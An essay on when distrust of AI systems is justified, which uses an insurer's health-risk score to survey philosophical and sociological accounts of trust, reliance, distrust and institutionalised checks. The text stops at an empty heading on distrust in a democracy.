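# Healthy Distrust of AI Systems: When Distrust Is Justified and What It Is For

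## What trust, reliance and distrust are

Healthy distrust of AI is a justified wariness towards a particular use of an AI system. It concerns who uses the system, on whom and for what, so people can have good reason for it even when the software works as its designers intended. Paaßen, Alpsancar and two colleagues at the German universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn proposed the term in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025). Much research on AI and trust looks for ways to build systems that people will trust, while Paaßen and colleagues asked whether people are sometimes right not to trust them.

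### The insurer's score

Their example is software that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses. Independent agencies have certified that it meets all the usual requirements, and to make the case harder, we can also assume its estimates are accurate. A health insurer uses the score to raise a customer's premium or refuse her cover. Should she trust the software?

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, already lists AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as a high-risk use. In July 2026, when *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarised European actuaries' comments on the Commission's draft guidance, it was still unclear how many pricing models this entry would cover.

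Paaßen and colleagues think that the customer would probably distrust the score. They think one could defend her distrust by arguing that the company has a financial incentive to overestimate her risk and overcharge her, that she has too little insight into how the software calculates the score, or that perhaps a machine should never make decisions with such high stakes. For the last view, they cite Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (2023).

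The incentive looks like the strongest of these, and also the oddest, because Paaßen and colleagues say it holds even if the company overcharges no one. In her influential essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier offers a way to explain why a motive nobody has acted on might count against the insurer. She argues that trusting someone is rational as long as one has no reason to suspect that they have strong motives that conflict with what the trust demands. Even with such a reason, trust can be rational if one is confident that those motives will not prevail.

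A profit motive alone does not meet that description. Baier's shopkeeper also wants profits, and his customers can count on this motive to make him guard his shelves against poisoners. The insurer, however, earns more when its customer pays a higher premium, so her reason for distrust depends largely on what holds the motive in check, such as a rival who would quote her less or a regulator who compares predicted illness with actual illness. If such checks work, and she can see that they work, the incentive gives her much less reason for distrust. If there are none, she can infer little about next year from the company's clean record.

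Her lack of insight into the software is, on its own, a weaker reason for distrust. Few people could explain how a lift works, but hardly anyone distrusts lifts for that reason. Ignorance leaves her without grounds for trust, but it does not give her grounds for distrust. It matters more when combined with the company's incentive to overcharge, because the company can get away with overcharges that its customers cannot detect.

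The objection to letting a machine decide at all is different. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe it as a question of legitimacy, meaning whether it is fair to deploy such a system at all, regardless of how it treats one group relative to another. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that this question comes before any question of fairness, because legitimacy determines whether a system should have power over people, while fairness determines only how it should use that power. A customer could raise this objection even if her insurer were a charity that published its code and had nothing to gain from high premiums. But she could also raise it while believing the insurer to be perfectly honest, so in ordinary speech it is closer to disapproval than to distrust. It counts as distrust only on a broad definition, such as the one Paaßen and colleagues adopt.

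### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether she "should trust the score" can mean several things. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform, whatever one feels about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on chairs and on the weather. Trust, in the sense most disciplines share, is a willingness to depend on someone or something under uncertainty, with something at stake. People might trust even a chair in this sense, so many philosophers add a further condition.

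Baier holds that to trust people is to depend on their good will towards oneself, whereas mere reliance can rest on their habits, fears or greed. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. A person who trusts is open to betrayal as well as disappointment. Baier therefore first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

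People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier imagines a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. People still buy food there because they have to eat, but they no longer trust others not to poison it. They rely instead on others' fear of the new security guards.

The betrayal test has difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes parents who lend a teenager the car, believing the teenager may well abuse the privilege but hoping that being treated as responsible will encourage responsibility. If the teenager dents the car, the parents will feel disappointed but hardly betrayed, yet many philosophers call what they did trust. Others doubt that good will is what distinguishes trust from reliance. The test is still useful in the insurance case because it separates the customer's possible complaints about the software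 from those about the insurer. If her risk score is wrong, she has no more reason to feel betrayed by the software than by a broken alarm clock, but she could reasonably feel betrayed by an insurer that had committed to treating her fairly. Some of what people call distrust of an AI system may therefore be distrust of whoever runs it.

Suppose that she pays the higher premium anyway. It would be a mistake to conclude that she trusts the insurer. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As-if trust*, tell of a man in rainy northern England with a leaking roof, a handful of emergency roofers to choose from and mixed reviews for all of them. He pays thousands of pounds in advance and hopes. In their terms he acts as if he trusted, because he has so few options, and they think that much of what passes for trust is like this. (They say the same of the parents with the car.)

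MacKenzie and Moore discuss the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that people tell pollsters they distrust companies and politicians but still buy from the companies and vote for the politicians. O'Neill took this as a sign that people trust more than they admit. MacKenzie and Moore reply that the respondents may be telling the truth, and carry on because the consequences of refusing would be too serious. They do not claim to know which explanation is right in general, but theirs is at least as plausible as O'Neill's for a product as hard to go without as health insurance. Sales figures for such a product are therefore weak evidence of trust.

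Trust is one party's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party, so either can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust *justified* when it rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the person trusted is trustworthy. Trust in a skilled fraudster can be justified without being well-grounded. The same distinction should apply to distrust, which helps with the puzzle about the insurer's incentive. A customer who sees that an insurer has a strong incentive to overcharge, and no check on it, may have good evidence for distrusting the insurer even if it has never cheated anyone. Her distrust would be justified but unfair to the insurer, which gives an honest insurer a reason to submit to checks that its customers can see.

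Certificates address the trustworthiness of a system, or some features of it. Paaßen and colleagues object that lists of requirements for trustworthy AI seem to assume that trust will follow once a system meets them all, without considering whether people will in fact trust the system or whether they should. Insurers also try to build trust. According to the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley helped develop a Public Trust Index with which insurers can measure their trustworthiness and learn techniques for gaining trust. Trust-building of this kind aims to bring about trust through design, certificates or explanations. If we ask when distrust is right, we leave open whether trust should be the goal, and we may find that people have judged their situation correctly and that the use of the system should change.

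### Distrust is more than missing trust

Most philosophers think distrust is more than the absence of trust, and Jason D'Cruz explains why in *Trust and Distrust* (2020). He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning. He has no evidence about their abilities in that area and has formed no view. Trust and distrust are what logicians call contraries, meaning that one cannot hold both towards the same person on the same matter but can easily hold neither. People most often hold neither towards strangers. The man with the leaking roof did not distrust his roofers before he paid them, because he had little evidence either way.

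Paul Faulkner, whose argument D'Cruz reports, disagrees. He thinks the neutral gap between trust and distrust appears only if trust always concerns a particular task. Where trust is the standing background between two people, he argues, losing it results in distrust. D'Cruz answers that this applies to people whose trust has broken down, not to people who never had any. Even a breakdown can end in neutrality. We may learn that someone with a spotless record had no feasible option except to be reliable, and conclude that the record was never evidence of anything. Similarly, if an insurance customer discovers that her insurer kept its premiums fair only because a regulator was watching, she loses the basis for her confidence, but she has not yet learned that the company would cheat her if it could.

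D'Cruz's reply seems right, and the difference between lacking trust and distrusting matters in practice. Someone who doesn't trust an insurer because she knows nothing about it may come to trust it after reading a leaflet about its methods, but if she distrusts it because of what it stands to gain, she may dismiss the same leaflet as a sales pitch.

Distrust also differs from non-reliance. Someone who doesn't ask a colleague for help because she is busy does not thereby distrust her. Hawley, as D'Cruz reports her, distinguishes the two by asking whether a mistake would call for an apology. Someone who wrongly distrusts a colleague owes her an apology, while someone who merely fails to notice how reliably sociable she is does not. People mind being distrusted because distrust implies an accusation, or at least a low opinion. Reliance can continue after trust ends, and it can also coexist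 with active distrust. People who must depend on someone they distrust tend to keep as much distance as they can, though a person with health insurance may not be able to keep much distance from the insurer.

D'Cruz writes that the low opinion can concern a person's competence, integrity or good will, and that these doubts spread differently. I may distrust you with my wiring and be content to let you do the plumbing, although that doubt will spread too if I suspect that you do not know the limits of your skill. If I think you are indifferent to what happens to me, I will distrust you across many matters at once.

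### Wrong outputs and unwelcome uses

For AI systems, doubt about competence concerns whether a system's output is likely to be wrong, while doubt about good will concerns whether the use of that output goes against one's interests. The second doubt can be justified without the first. MacKenzie and Moore, writing about politics, point out that it makes no sense to trust a person whose aims are diametrically opposed to yours, even if that person is competent, reliable and honest.

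The answers can differ widely. In an invented example, two customers face an illness that costs €50,000 to treat. One has a 2 per cent chance of falling ill and the other a 20 per cent chance, so their expected costs are €1,000 and €10,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart and only aims to cover its costs charges each of them the average, €5,500. If it then buys software that scores their risk with perfect accuracy, the premiums become €1,000 and €10,000, and the high-risk customer pays €4,500 more than before. Her score is correct, but she would have been better off if the software had underestimated her risk.

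If a hospital used the same score to decide whom to invite for early screening, the score would be just as likely to be wrong, but the customer at high risk would probably welcome its use. Paaßen and colleagues therefore attach distrust to a *usage practice*, a particular use of a system by particular people for a particular purpose, and not to the system alone. The insurer and the hospital are *deployers*, the organisations that decide to use the system. The customer is an *affected person*, because the score is used to help decide something about her and she did not choose its use. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly argues that one has to judge the harms of such systems in their organisational and political setting, because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

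The two questions are related in one respect. An insurer that gains from high scores has a reason to tolerate errors that push scores upwards, so a conflict of interest is some evidence that the output may also be wrong. An audit can test for that by checking how many of the people to whom the software gave a 20 per cent risk later fell ill. If about a fifth of them did, the worry about inflated scores largely goes away for that group, but the extra €4,500 remains.

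The extra €4,500 does not prove that distrust is justified either. The customer at low risk saves the same amount, and could say that she had been overpaying all along. Paaßen and colleagues write of *justified* interests for this or a similar reason. Whether a person at high risk has a justified interest in sharing her costs with healthier people depends on what health insurance is for, which we cannot determine by testing the software.

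## 1950 to 1999: trust gains its good name and sociologists find a use for distrust

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists and sociologists were more likely to see distrust as a defect in a person or a society than to ask whether it was justified. From the late 1960s, a few sociologists began to describe it as something people and institutions can use.

### How distrust got its bad name

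The German historian Ute Frevert calls trust an "obsession of modernity". Paaßen and colleagues summarise her 2013 history, which covers German documents from the eighteenth century onwards. At first people wrote mainly of trust in God. In the nineteenth century they applied the word to family and friends, and it became warmer and more moral. Modern people were supposed to be trusting and trustworthy, though not too trusting. In the twentieth century they extended the word to employers, politicians and trade organisations. For a time the word lost some of its moral tone, because trust in an official depended on competence and results. After about 1950 the moral tone returned, even in politics and shopping, where people had previously spoken of confidence. Frevert concludes that those who appeal for trust make impersonal dealings feel personal, and profit from doing so.

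A Volkswagen advertisement of October 2015 fits her description well. After manipulating the exhaust emissions of its cars, the company told customers that it had destroyed the most important part of those cars, "your trust". In *Mistrust*, Mühlfried (2019) objects that such talk moves attention from what a company did to how people feel about it. Their distrust becomes the problem to solve, and an insurer that thinks this way is unlikely to ask whether its customers are right to distrust it.

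Psychology seemed to give the moral ideal of trust a natural basis. In *Childhood and Society* (1950), the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson argued that infants acquire a basic trust through their relationship with their mother, that it lasts for life and that a healthy personality needs it. He thought people also need some mistrust, but his readers mostly remembered what he said about trust. According to Frevert, the ability to trust had become a measure of mental health by the end of the century.

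In 1967, the American psychologist Julian Rotter introduced a questionnaire to measure trust, which he defined as a general expectation, learned from experience, that one can rely on the word or promise of other people and groups. The questionnaire places each respondent on a single scale from low trust to high trust, so distrust counts as low trust. One of its statements recommends caution with strangers until they have given evidence that they are trustworthy. People who agree with it get a lower trust score, even though the advice is sensible in many situations. Rotter wanted to measure a stable trait, so his scale was not designed to assess whether a person's wariness was justified in a particular case.

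Mühlfried reports that in the 1990s the political scientist Francis Fukuyama classed Germany, the United States and Japan as high-trust societies and France, Italy and the post-Soviet states as low-trust ones, and held that trust leads to political stability and economic success. On such a view, a government that people distrust has a duty to overcome that distrust.

### What trust and distrust do

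The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann asked what trust does for people rather than whether it is good. *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), whose part on trust first appeared in German in 1968, starts from the observation that the future contains far more possibilities than can ever come about, and nobody could prepare for all of them. Luhmann writes that a person without any trust could not even get up in the morning. Such a person could not distrust anything in particular either, because precautions depend on trust in something else. Someone who locks the door against burglars, for instance, trusts the lock.

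Trust solves this problem by ruling out most possibilities in advance. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter act as if the evening will go well and stop thinking about the many ways it might not. Their trust reduces the number of possible futures they have to deal with, though it does not make the babysitter any more reliable. This reduction is what sociologists, following Luhmann, mean when they say that trust reduces complexity.

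Distrust, like trust, allows people to act by settling them on one expectation. Cofta (2006), in *Distrust*, summarises the point by calling distrust a "functional equivalent" of trust. Parents who distrust the babysitter expect the evening to go badly, so they can cancel or ask a neighbour to look in.

But distrust takes them more effort. In his chapter on distrust, Luhmann observes that people who distrust need more information but accept fewer sources of it, and that their precautions leave them little energy to find out whether they were wrong. Trust is easier, but that doesn't make it better, since precautions against a bad babysitter are worth the trouble. *Trust and society*, a later reworking of his theory, rejects the common view that more trust makes a better society, because cooperation can also make a society rigid. Still, the person who distrusts usually has to do the extra work,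 even if someone else's conduct gave her the reason. A customer who distrusts her insurer has to read the small print, ask for her records and compare quotes in her own time.

### Confidence and trust, danger and risk

Hardly anyone can do without money, courts or medicine the way parents can do without a babysitter. People cannot check the character of everyone who runs these systems, so they depend on what Luhmann in 1968 called "system trust". His later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000), first published in 1988, instead reserves "trust" for cases in which people see themselves as having a choice, and uses "confidence" where they do not consider any alternative.

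Someone out for a Sunday walk is confident that the cars will stay on the road. The buyer of a used car trusts, because he could have kept his money. If a car hits the walker, she will blame the driver, but if the used car breaks down, the buyer will also regret his decision. Luhmann adds that a choice requires trust only where the possible damage may exceed the hoped-for advantage, since otherwise ordinary calculation would be enough. Whether people have confidence or trust depends on how they see their situation, not on how likely they are to be disappointed. A patient may see a visit to the doctor as reliance on a medical system she cannot avoid, which is confidence, or as a risky choice of this doctor over others, which is trust.

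People who lose confidence react differently from people who lack trust. Those who lose confidence in a system feel alienated but go on using it because they have no way out. They can only "feel unhappy and complain about it", as Luhmann puts it. Those who lack trust hold back, for instance by putting off seeing a doctor or by not investing. Luhmann's example is wealthy Brazilians who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings instead of industry. Each lack can then make the other worse. For example, when nobody invests, the economy gives people little reason for confidence.

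This account of trust relies on a distinction between risk and danger. A risk is possible harm that would result from one's own decision, while a danger is possible harm from an outside cause. *Unlocking Luhmann*, a 2021 glossary of his theory by Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, gives the usual example of the umbrella. Before there were umbrellas, getting wet was a danger. Now that umbrellas are easy to get, it is a risk, because it can result from the decision to leave home without one. Taking an umbrella brings a different risk, that of losing it.

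Whether something is a risk or a danger therefore depends on who faces it. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a sixteenth-century sailor who takes a risk by signing on to cross the Atlantic although he knows about pirates. A slave forced to make the same crossing faces a danger, even though the pirates are equally likely to capture both.

One person's risk can also be another's danger. According to *Unlocking Luhmann*, smokers accept the harm they may do to themselves, yet object to polluted air even if they know that smoking can be worse for them. The glossary concludes that no rational argument can convince people who live near a planned power plant that its risks are acceptable. This is surely too strong, because people sometimes accept such plants, especially if they have had a say or get a share of the gains. But showing people that harm is unlikely does not, by itself, resolve their complaint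 about who made the decision.

### The deployer's risk and the affected person's danger

Paaßen and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. An insurer that adopts a health score takes a risk, because it accepts that the software may misprice its policies or drive customers away in exchange for the profit it expects. For the customer, the higher premium is a danger, because she had no part in the decision that caused it. Luhmann links trust to risk alone, so Paaßen and colleagues conclude that from his perspective it is meaningless to expect people in her position to trust the AI. She can have confidence or lack it, and as a citizen she can criticise the institutions that use the system. Their example is a student who questions the quality of an education in which AI tools assist with all the reading and writing.

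The conclusion depends heavily on Luhmann's definition of trust. Children trust parents they did not choose, and Erikson built his theory on that kind of trust. In the broader sense that most disciplines share, a customer can trust an insurer even when no other will cover her. A narrower version of the argument is still useful. When a company asks a customer to trust software she cannot refuse, it is asking for a favourable attitude without giving her a decision to make.

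Luhmann's view also has an awkward consequence for the idea of healthy distrust. He treats distrust, like trust, as something people decide on, and he sees no occasion for that decision when they cannot avoid a system. If the customer cannot trust the score because she has no choice, then she cannot distrust it either, and only deployers could have healthy distrust. Paaßen and colleagues avoid this result by using "distrust" more broadly, for a stance people can take even towards something they cannot avoid. That seems reasonable, but it would then be consistent to say that affected people can also trust in this broad sense, and that asking for their trust is often unjustified rather than meaningless.

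Luhmann writes that confidence can turn into trust if people can avoid a relationship or believe that they can. An opt-out is the clearest case. If the customer can refuse scoring and still buy similar cover at a similar price, she takes a risk by agreeing to be scored, and the insurer can sensibly ask for her trust. But if the policy without a score costs €3,000 more, she has little more choice than the man with the leaking roof.

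Even a real opt-out has a drawback. As with the umbrella, once people can protect themselves, others can hold them responsible if they don't. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of prenatal diagnosis. Now that the test exists, expectant parents who try to ignore it have in effect decided against it. Similarly, an insurer that hides its opt-out in a form can tell a customer that she agreed to the score. She is then blamed as if she had chosen to take a risk, though she has hardly more control than she had when it was a danger.

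A right of appeal, by contrast, applies only after the insurer has used the score. The customer still cannot avoid the score, so that danger remains. But she can now decide whether to spend time and perhaps money contesting the result, and whether to trust or distrust the body that hears her appeal. The right gives her very little if that body almost never changes a decision.

Voting gives the customer even less control, since she shares the decision with millions of others. Luhmann thinks that elections turn political confidence into trust "to some extent", at least for those whose party wins, and that trust turns back into confidence when people come to believe that their votes have no influence. If she voted for a government that allowed health scores, she had a very small part in taking the risk, but if she voted against it and lost, she faces a danger, much as she did before the election.

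People inside the insurance company can also face dangers from other people's decisions. A clerk may have to apply the score every day without having had a say in whether to adopt the system. It therefore seems better to ask who made each decision than to divide people into deployers who take risks and affected persons who face dangers. Paaßen and colleagues list several such decisions: whether to use AI in a field at all, whether to regulate it, how to deploy it and whether to follow a particular recommendation.

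### Distrust built into institutions

If distrust is a burden for individuals, and many can do little with it on their own, institutions might help. Luhmann suggests that law can interrupt the cycle in which lost confidence and lost trust reinforce each other, because people who are sure of their legal rights find it easier to trust in other relationships. He credits the American sociologist Bernard Barber with the same point.

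Barber's *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983) distinguishes three expectations that trust can involve: that the natural and moral order will continue, that people in a role will be technically competent, and that those with a duty of care will put others' interests before their own. Barber used the term *rational distrust* for distrust based on evidence that someone lacks competence or fails in their duty, and he thought democracies need some of it to hold the powerful to account.

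Luhmann complained that Barber's classification shows how trust can fail, but not how people come to trust despite that possibility. However, someone who wants to know what to do about distrust needs to know how trust can fail. A customer who doubts that the score is accurate needs someone to test the software. If she doubts that the insurer cares about her interests, a test will not help her much, and she needs someone to check what the insurer does with the score.

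Two sociologists developed the idea of *institutionalised distrust* at the end of the 1990s. It consists of rules, such as audits and appeals, that check the powerful whether or not anyone suspects them. Some laws on AI now do the same. Mühlfried reads the US Constitution in this way, as full of mistrust towards the state. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka, in *Trust* (1999), counted regular elections, limited terms of office, independent courts and the division of powers among such rules. He also described the paradox that building more distrust into a democracy's institutions allows its citizens to trust more.

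The paradox is easier to understand with some numbers. Suppose a customer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her insurer will overcharge her by €1,000. Her expected loss is €200. If regular audits deter the insurer and cut the chance to one in ten, and a successful appeal would get €800 back, she would lose only €200 if overcharged, and her expected loss falls to €20. She can now deal with the insurer more readily, because the rules make it less likely to cheat and reduce what she would lose if it did.

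Baier would say that the customer only relies on the insurer, as the shoppers count on the guards to deter poisoners. Sztompka defines trust as a bet on what other people will do, and by that definition the customer does trust her insurer more. The disagreement matters in practice if the regulator loses its budget. If her willingness to rely on the insurer rests only on the audits, it should disappear as soon as she hears the news, but some of it may survive if years of fair dealing have also convinced her that the insurer means well.

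A customer who demands proof that her insurer has not cheated her implies that it might have, whereas an audit that every insurer must undergo accuses none of them. Cofta argues for this reason that auditing a company's accounts is ordinary prudence, not a sign of distrust towards its accountants. He is right in the everyday sense of "distrust", but "institutionalised distrust" refers to the assumption behind the rules that anyone who holds power might abuse it, not to anyone's opinion of the people who currently hold it.

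Sztompka added a second paradox, that a democracy should have many such checks available but use them sparingly. Constant lawsuits and inquiries would suggest that nobody is trustworthy. But an unused check looks the same from outside whether it deters abuse perfectly or does not work at all, so someone has to use it from time to time to find out which is true.

Those who check others must also be checked, a problem the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite took up in *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998). He wanted institutions to contain distrust while people learn to treat one another as trustworthy. If each guardian answers only to a higher one, corruption at the top can spoil everything below it. Braithwaite proposed arranging the guardians in a circle, so that others can check each one. An insurance regulator, for example, could audit insurers while courts review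 its decisions and journalists report on both. This arrangement does not help much if the regulator, courts and journalists all depend on the same company for information about the insurers' software.

### Distrust as a form of work

Institutions still need people who notice that something is wrong. Mühlfried sees mistrust as a kind of labour ("mistrust" is his translator's word for the German *Misstrauen*, which also means distrust). People who merely lack trust may become anxious or indifferent and do nothing, while those who distrust expect that something may fail, so they look for alternatives and take precautions. Paaßen and colleagues take from his work the idea that distrust can reduce complexity, as Luhmann thought, but can also lead people to engage with that complexity by questioning and trying to understand what they had taken for granted.

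Mühlfried gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a Soviet air defence bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the computer system reported that a missile was on its way from Montana. The Soviet leadership would have 28 minutes to decide whether to strike back. Petrov did not pass the report on, even when the system reported four more missiles. He checked satellite images, which showed no missiles but may have been unreliable in the poor light, then waited to see whether any appeared on radar. None did, and the alarm turned out to be false.

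In a 2014 documentary, Petrov gave his distrust of computers as his main reason. He also distrusted a military system that was prepared to extinguish all life on earth, so he doubted both the computers' output and what his superiors would do with it. The story is easy to admire because the alarm was false. If it had been real, his delay would have left the leadership much less time to respond, though someone who shared his distrust of the military might not have regretted that. Either way, his distrust led him to look for evidence from outside the computers, and the radar could settle the question.

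Distrust does not always lead to such a search. Mühlfried warns that distrustful people can come to see only what confirms their distrust, and he begins his book with voters who reject experts' facts along with the experts. Distrust of this kind reduces complexity crudely, because people settle every question before looking at the evidence. Whether they become this distrustful depends partly on their character, but also on whether they can find anything out.

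Mühlfried makes a similar argument about politics. When institutions leave room for distrust, he writes, people tend to express it within them, through scrutiny and political demands, but when institutions leave no room for it, people turn away from them altogether. He thinks that telling citizens they have a duty to trust only redirects their distrust.

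## 1986 to 2020: philosophers define distrust and ask when it is warranted

Sociologists described what distrust does for people and institutions, but judging whether someone is right to distrust also requires knowing what distrust is. Philosophers came to that question late. Baier's 1986 essay prompted much of the later debate about trust, but few contributors to that debate said much about distrust. Trudy Govier asked in 1992 when distrust is warranted. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley complained that philosophers still treated distrust as an afterthought or confused it with a lack of trust, and she offered a definition.

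### Hawley's commitment account

In one of Hawley's examples, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities, so you plan to eat her leftovers. If she finishes everything one day, you will be disappointed, but she owes you no apology. Hawley also does not rely on her own colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday. It would be offensive to say that she distrusts them in this respect, and if they surprised her with a bottle, she would have no reason to feel remorse.

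Nobody in these examples has committed to providing anything, and Hawley concludes that trust and distrust are appropriate only where someone has a commitment. According to D'Cruz, Hawley holds that you trust someone with a task if you think they are committed to it and you count on them to follow through, and that you distrust them if you think they are committed but do not count on them.

An example of the definition from the University of St Andrews is a politician who has committed himself to acting democratically but has a history of corruption. Voters distrust him if they believe he has made this commitment but do not count on him to keep it. A doctor who has no commitment to prescribing opioids gives a patient no reason to distrust him when he suggests another treatment. He would give her a reason if he neglected his commitment to her health.

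Hawley understands commitments very broadly. They can be unspoken, trivial or unwelcome, and a person can acquire them just by taking on a role. They need not be commitments to the person who trusts. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017) quotes her example of a friend who promises your daughter a lift home from a party. You drink several glasses of wine because you trust the friend to keep that promise. But two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert in the Wild West have no commitments to each other, so neither can trust or distrust the other to let him live, and if one shoots, he shows many vices but not untrustworthiness.

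Hawley's account has the advantage of not requiring a guess about motives. Parents may distrust a careless babysitter who is fond of their children. On her account, they do so because the babysitter has a commitment to watch the children and they do not count on her to meet it. If trust were reliance on good will, as Baier thought, distrust would seem to involve an expectation of ill will, which these parents need not have.

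However, "commitment" is so broad that people can disagree about whether one exists. A customer might say that an insurer's role commits it to pricing policies fairly, while the company might answer that it has promised only to pay valid claims. Whether the customer's attitude counts as appropriate distrust then depends on what insurers owe their customers, which is what the two disagree about. Hawley also doubted that people can trust a company in the way they trust a person. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), her main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups.

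### The trickster, the nephew and the financier

Several philosophers have looked for cases that meet Hawley's definition of distrust but are not distrust. D'Cruz adapts one from Richard Holton. A confidence trickster persuades you to promise him $1,000 to release a million-dollar inheritance. He relies on you to pay, but he hardly trusts you, since it would be ridiculous for him to feel betrayed if you saw through the scheme. Suppose he then worries that you will not pay and stops relying on you. He still seems to believe that you have committed to paying, but it would be odd to say that he distrusts you.

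Hawley anticipated the problem. She answers that you have no genuine commitment, only a mistaken belief that you have one, and that the trickster knows this. D'Cruz accepts this reply. Hawley still has to explain why a promise obtained by fraud creates no commitment when she counts so many unspoken and unwelcome commitments as genuine. That seems manageable, since hardly anyone thinks you would wrong the trickster by keeping your money.

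D'Cruz's own case of the nephew is harder. You face a difficult lawsuit, and your nephew, who has just earned his law degree, begs to represent you. You have no doubt that he is committed to doing it well, but you turn him down because he lacks experience. Read literally, the definition implies that you distrust him, yet you might reasonably deny it. D'Cruz thinks the answer depends on the details. If you suspect that he wants to use your case to start his practice, you distrust him. You may also distrust him if you think he is neglecting a professional duty to know his own limits. Hawley has a partial reply, because she holds that trustworthy people try to avoid commitments they are not competent to fulfil. On that view, a beginner who is honest about his inexperience gives you a reason to hire someone else, but not to distrust him.

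Another case is a financier who buys insurance against other people's defaults and makes money when they fail to repay. He believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay, and he does not rely on them to keep it. D'Cruz doubts that this is distrust, because a default is an opportunity for the financier and not a threat, and he suggests that distrust is essentially defensive. A defender of Hawley could reply that the financier does distrust the borrowers but doesn't mind if they default. However, a bank that refuses them a loan on the same evidence has to protect itself, while the financier has nothing to protect, and that does seem to be a difference in attitude.

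Tallant objects that people often decline to rely on a commitment for reasons unrelated to doubt. For example, Ethel is going on holiday, and her friend Alice promises to water her plants. Another friend, Alistair, then makes the same offer. He has had personal problems and would benefit from a reason to leave the house, so Ethel accepts his offer and declines Alice's. Ethel believes that Alice is committed and trusts her completely, but does not rely on her. Tallant revises the definition so that people distrust someone when their reason for not relying on her is that they have reservations about whether they can. He counts Ethel as trusting Alice because Ethel believes she could rely on Alice if she called on her.

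The repair works for Ethel but not for the financier, who has every reservation about the borrowers but nothing to fear from them. It also keeps Hawley's assumption that people do not rely on those they distrust. *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* (Kirton 2018) rejects that assumption. Kirton separates the activity of relying on someone from the mental state of feeling assured about them, and argues that distrust is wariness, the opposite of assurance. A person can therefore rely on someone and distrust them at the same time.

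Kirton is surely right about this. If distrust required not relying on someone, a patient could not distrust the only surgeon in town while letting that surgeon operate. D'Cruz avoids this problem in *Reasons to Renounce Distrust* (2017) by defining distrust as an emotionally charged withdrawal from relying on someone, *or a wish to withdraw*, because one sees that person as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity. This covers the patient, who would leave if she could. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he adds that distrust arises where we have "normative expectations" of people, meaning expectations about what they should do, not just predictions of what they will do. His definition keeps much of what Hawley wanted from commitments while allowing that people can distrust someone they still rely on.

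### King's distrust of white moderates

Krishnamurthy (2015), in *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust*, chose a narrower concept of distrust for its political usefulness rather than its fit with ordinary speech. She drew it from *Why We Can't Wait*, Martin Luther King Jr.'s account of the 1963 campaign against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. She interprets King as treating distrust as the confident belief that others will not act justly.

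King distrusted white moderates in this sense. They included clergymen who agreed that segregation was wrong but objected to his protests. He blamed their inaction on fear of change and of social ostracism, and on a failure to understand what Black citizens suffered, rather than on ill will. He did not think they were incapable of acting, since he thanked several white Southerners who had joined the cause. He was confident only that most would not act without pressure. Krishnamurthy points out that King would hardly have addressed his arguments to them if he had expected only inaction.

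Part of King's evidence was that Birmingham's merchants had broken a promise. Before the campaign, they agreed to remove the humiliating racial signs from their stores, and the activists stopped demonstrating. But a few signs came down only briefly, and the others stayed up. Krishnamurthy argues that the broken promise made King's distrust much stronger and led him to direct action. Activists held sit-ins and boycotted the shops. King reports that a few days before Easter, fewer than twenty Black shoppers in total entered the downtown stores, and that at the height of the campaign 2,500 demonstrators were in jail at once. In June, President Kennedy proposed the bill that became the Civil Rights Act.

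King's view of Bull Connor, the city's police commissioner, shows that trust and distrust need different evidence. King granted that Connor's officers had at times shown restraint in public, but he thought Connor wanted to defeat the demonstrations and preserve segregation. Krishnamurthy infers that for King, trust required confidence that people would act justly for the right reasons. To distrust them, he only had to expect that they would fail to act justly, whatever their reasons.

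She also distinguishes horizontal distrust, which is between fellow citizens, from vertical distrust, which people direct at institutions and the officials who have power over them. Social distrust concerns people as members of a group and can overlap with either. When Birmingham elected Albert Boutwell mayor, King thought him gentler than Connor but was not reassured, because Boutwell also supported segregation and King expected any Birmingham administration to need pressure before it would act.

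D'Cruz thinks Krishnamurthy's account of distrust is too demanding because it requires a confident belief. Someone may distrust a doctor because she seems inattentive or too friendly with drug companies, without predicting any particular failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that Krishnamurthy was only trying to explain how distrust can motivate resistance to tyranny, so her account need not cover such cases.

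How confident a person should be in her distrust also depends on what she will do about it. Suppose a patient suspects that her surgeon has recommended a needless operation, and she would pay €10,000 to avoid the pain and lost work it would cause. A second opinion costs €100 and would settle the matter. It is worth getting if the chance that the operation is needless exceeds 1 per cent, even if she is far from confident that it is. But people who face jail for acting on their distrust, as the demonstrators in Birmingham did, have good reason to want to be much surer.

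### Distrust in a democracy

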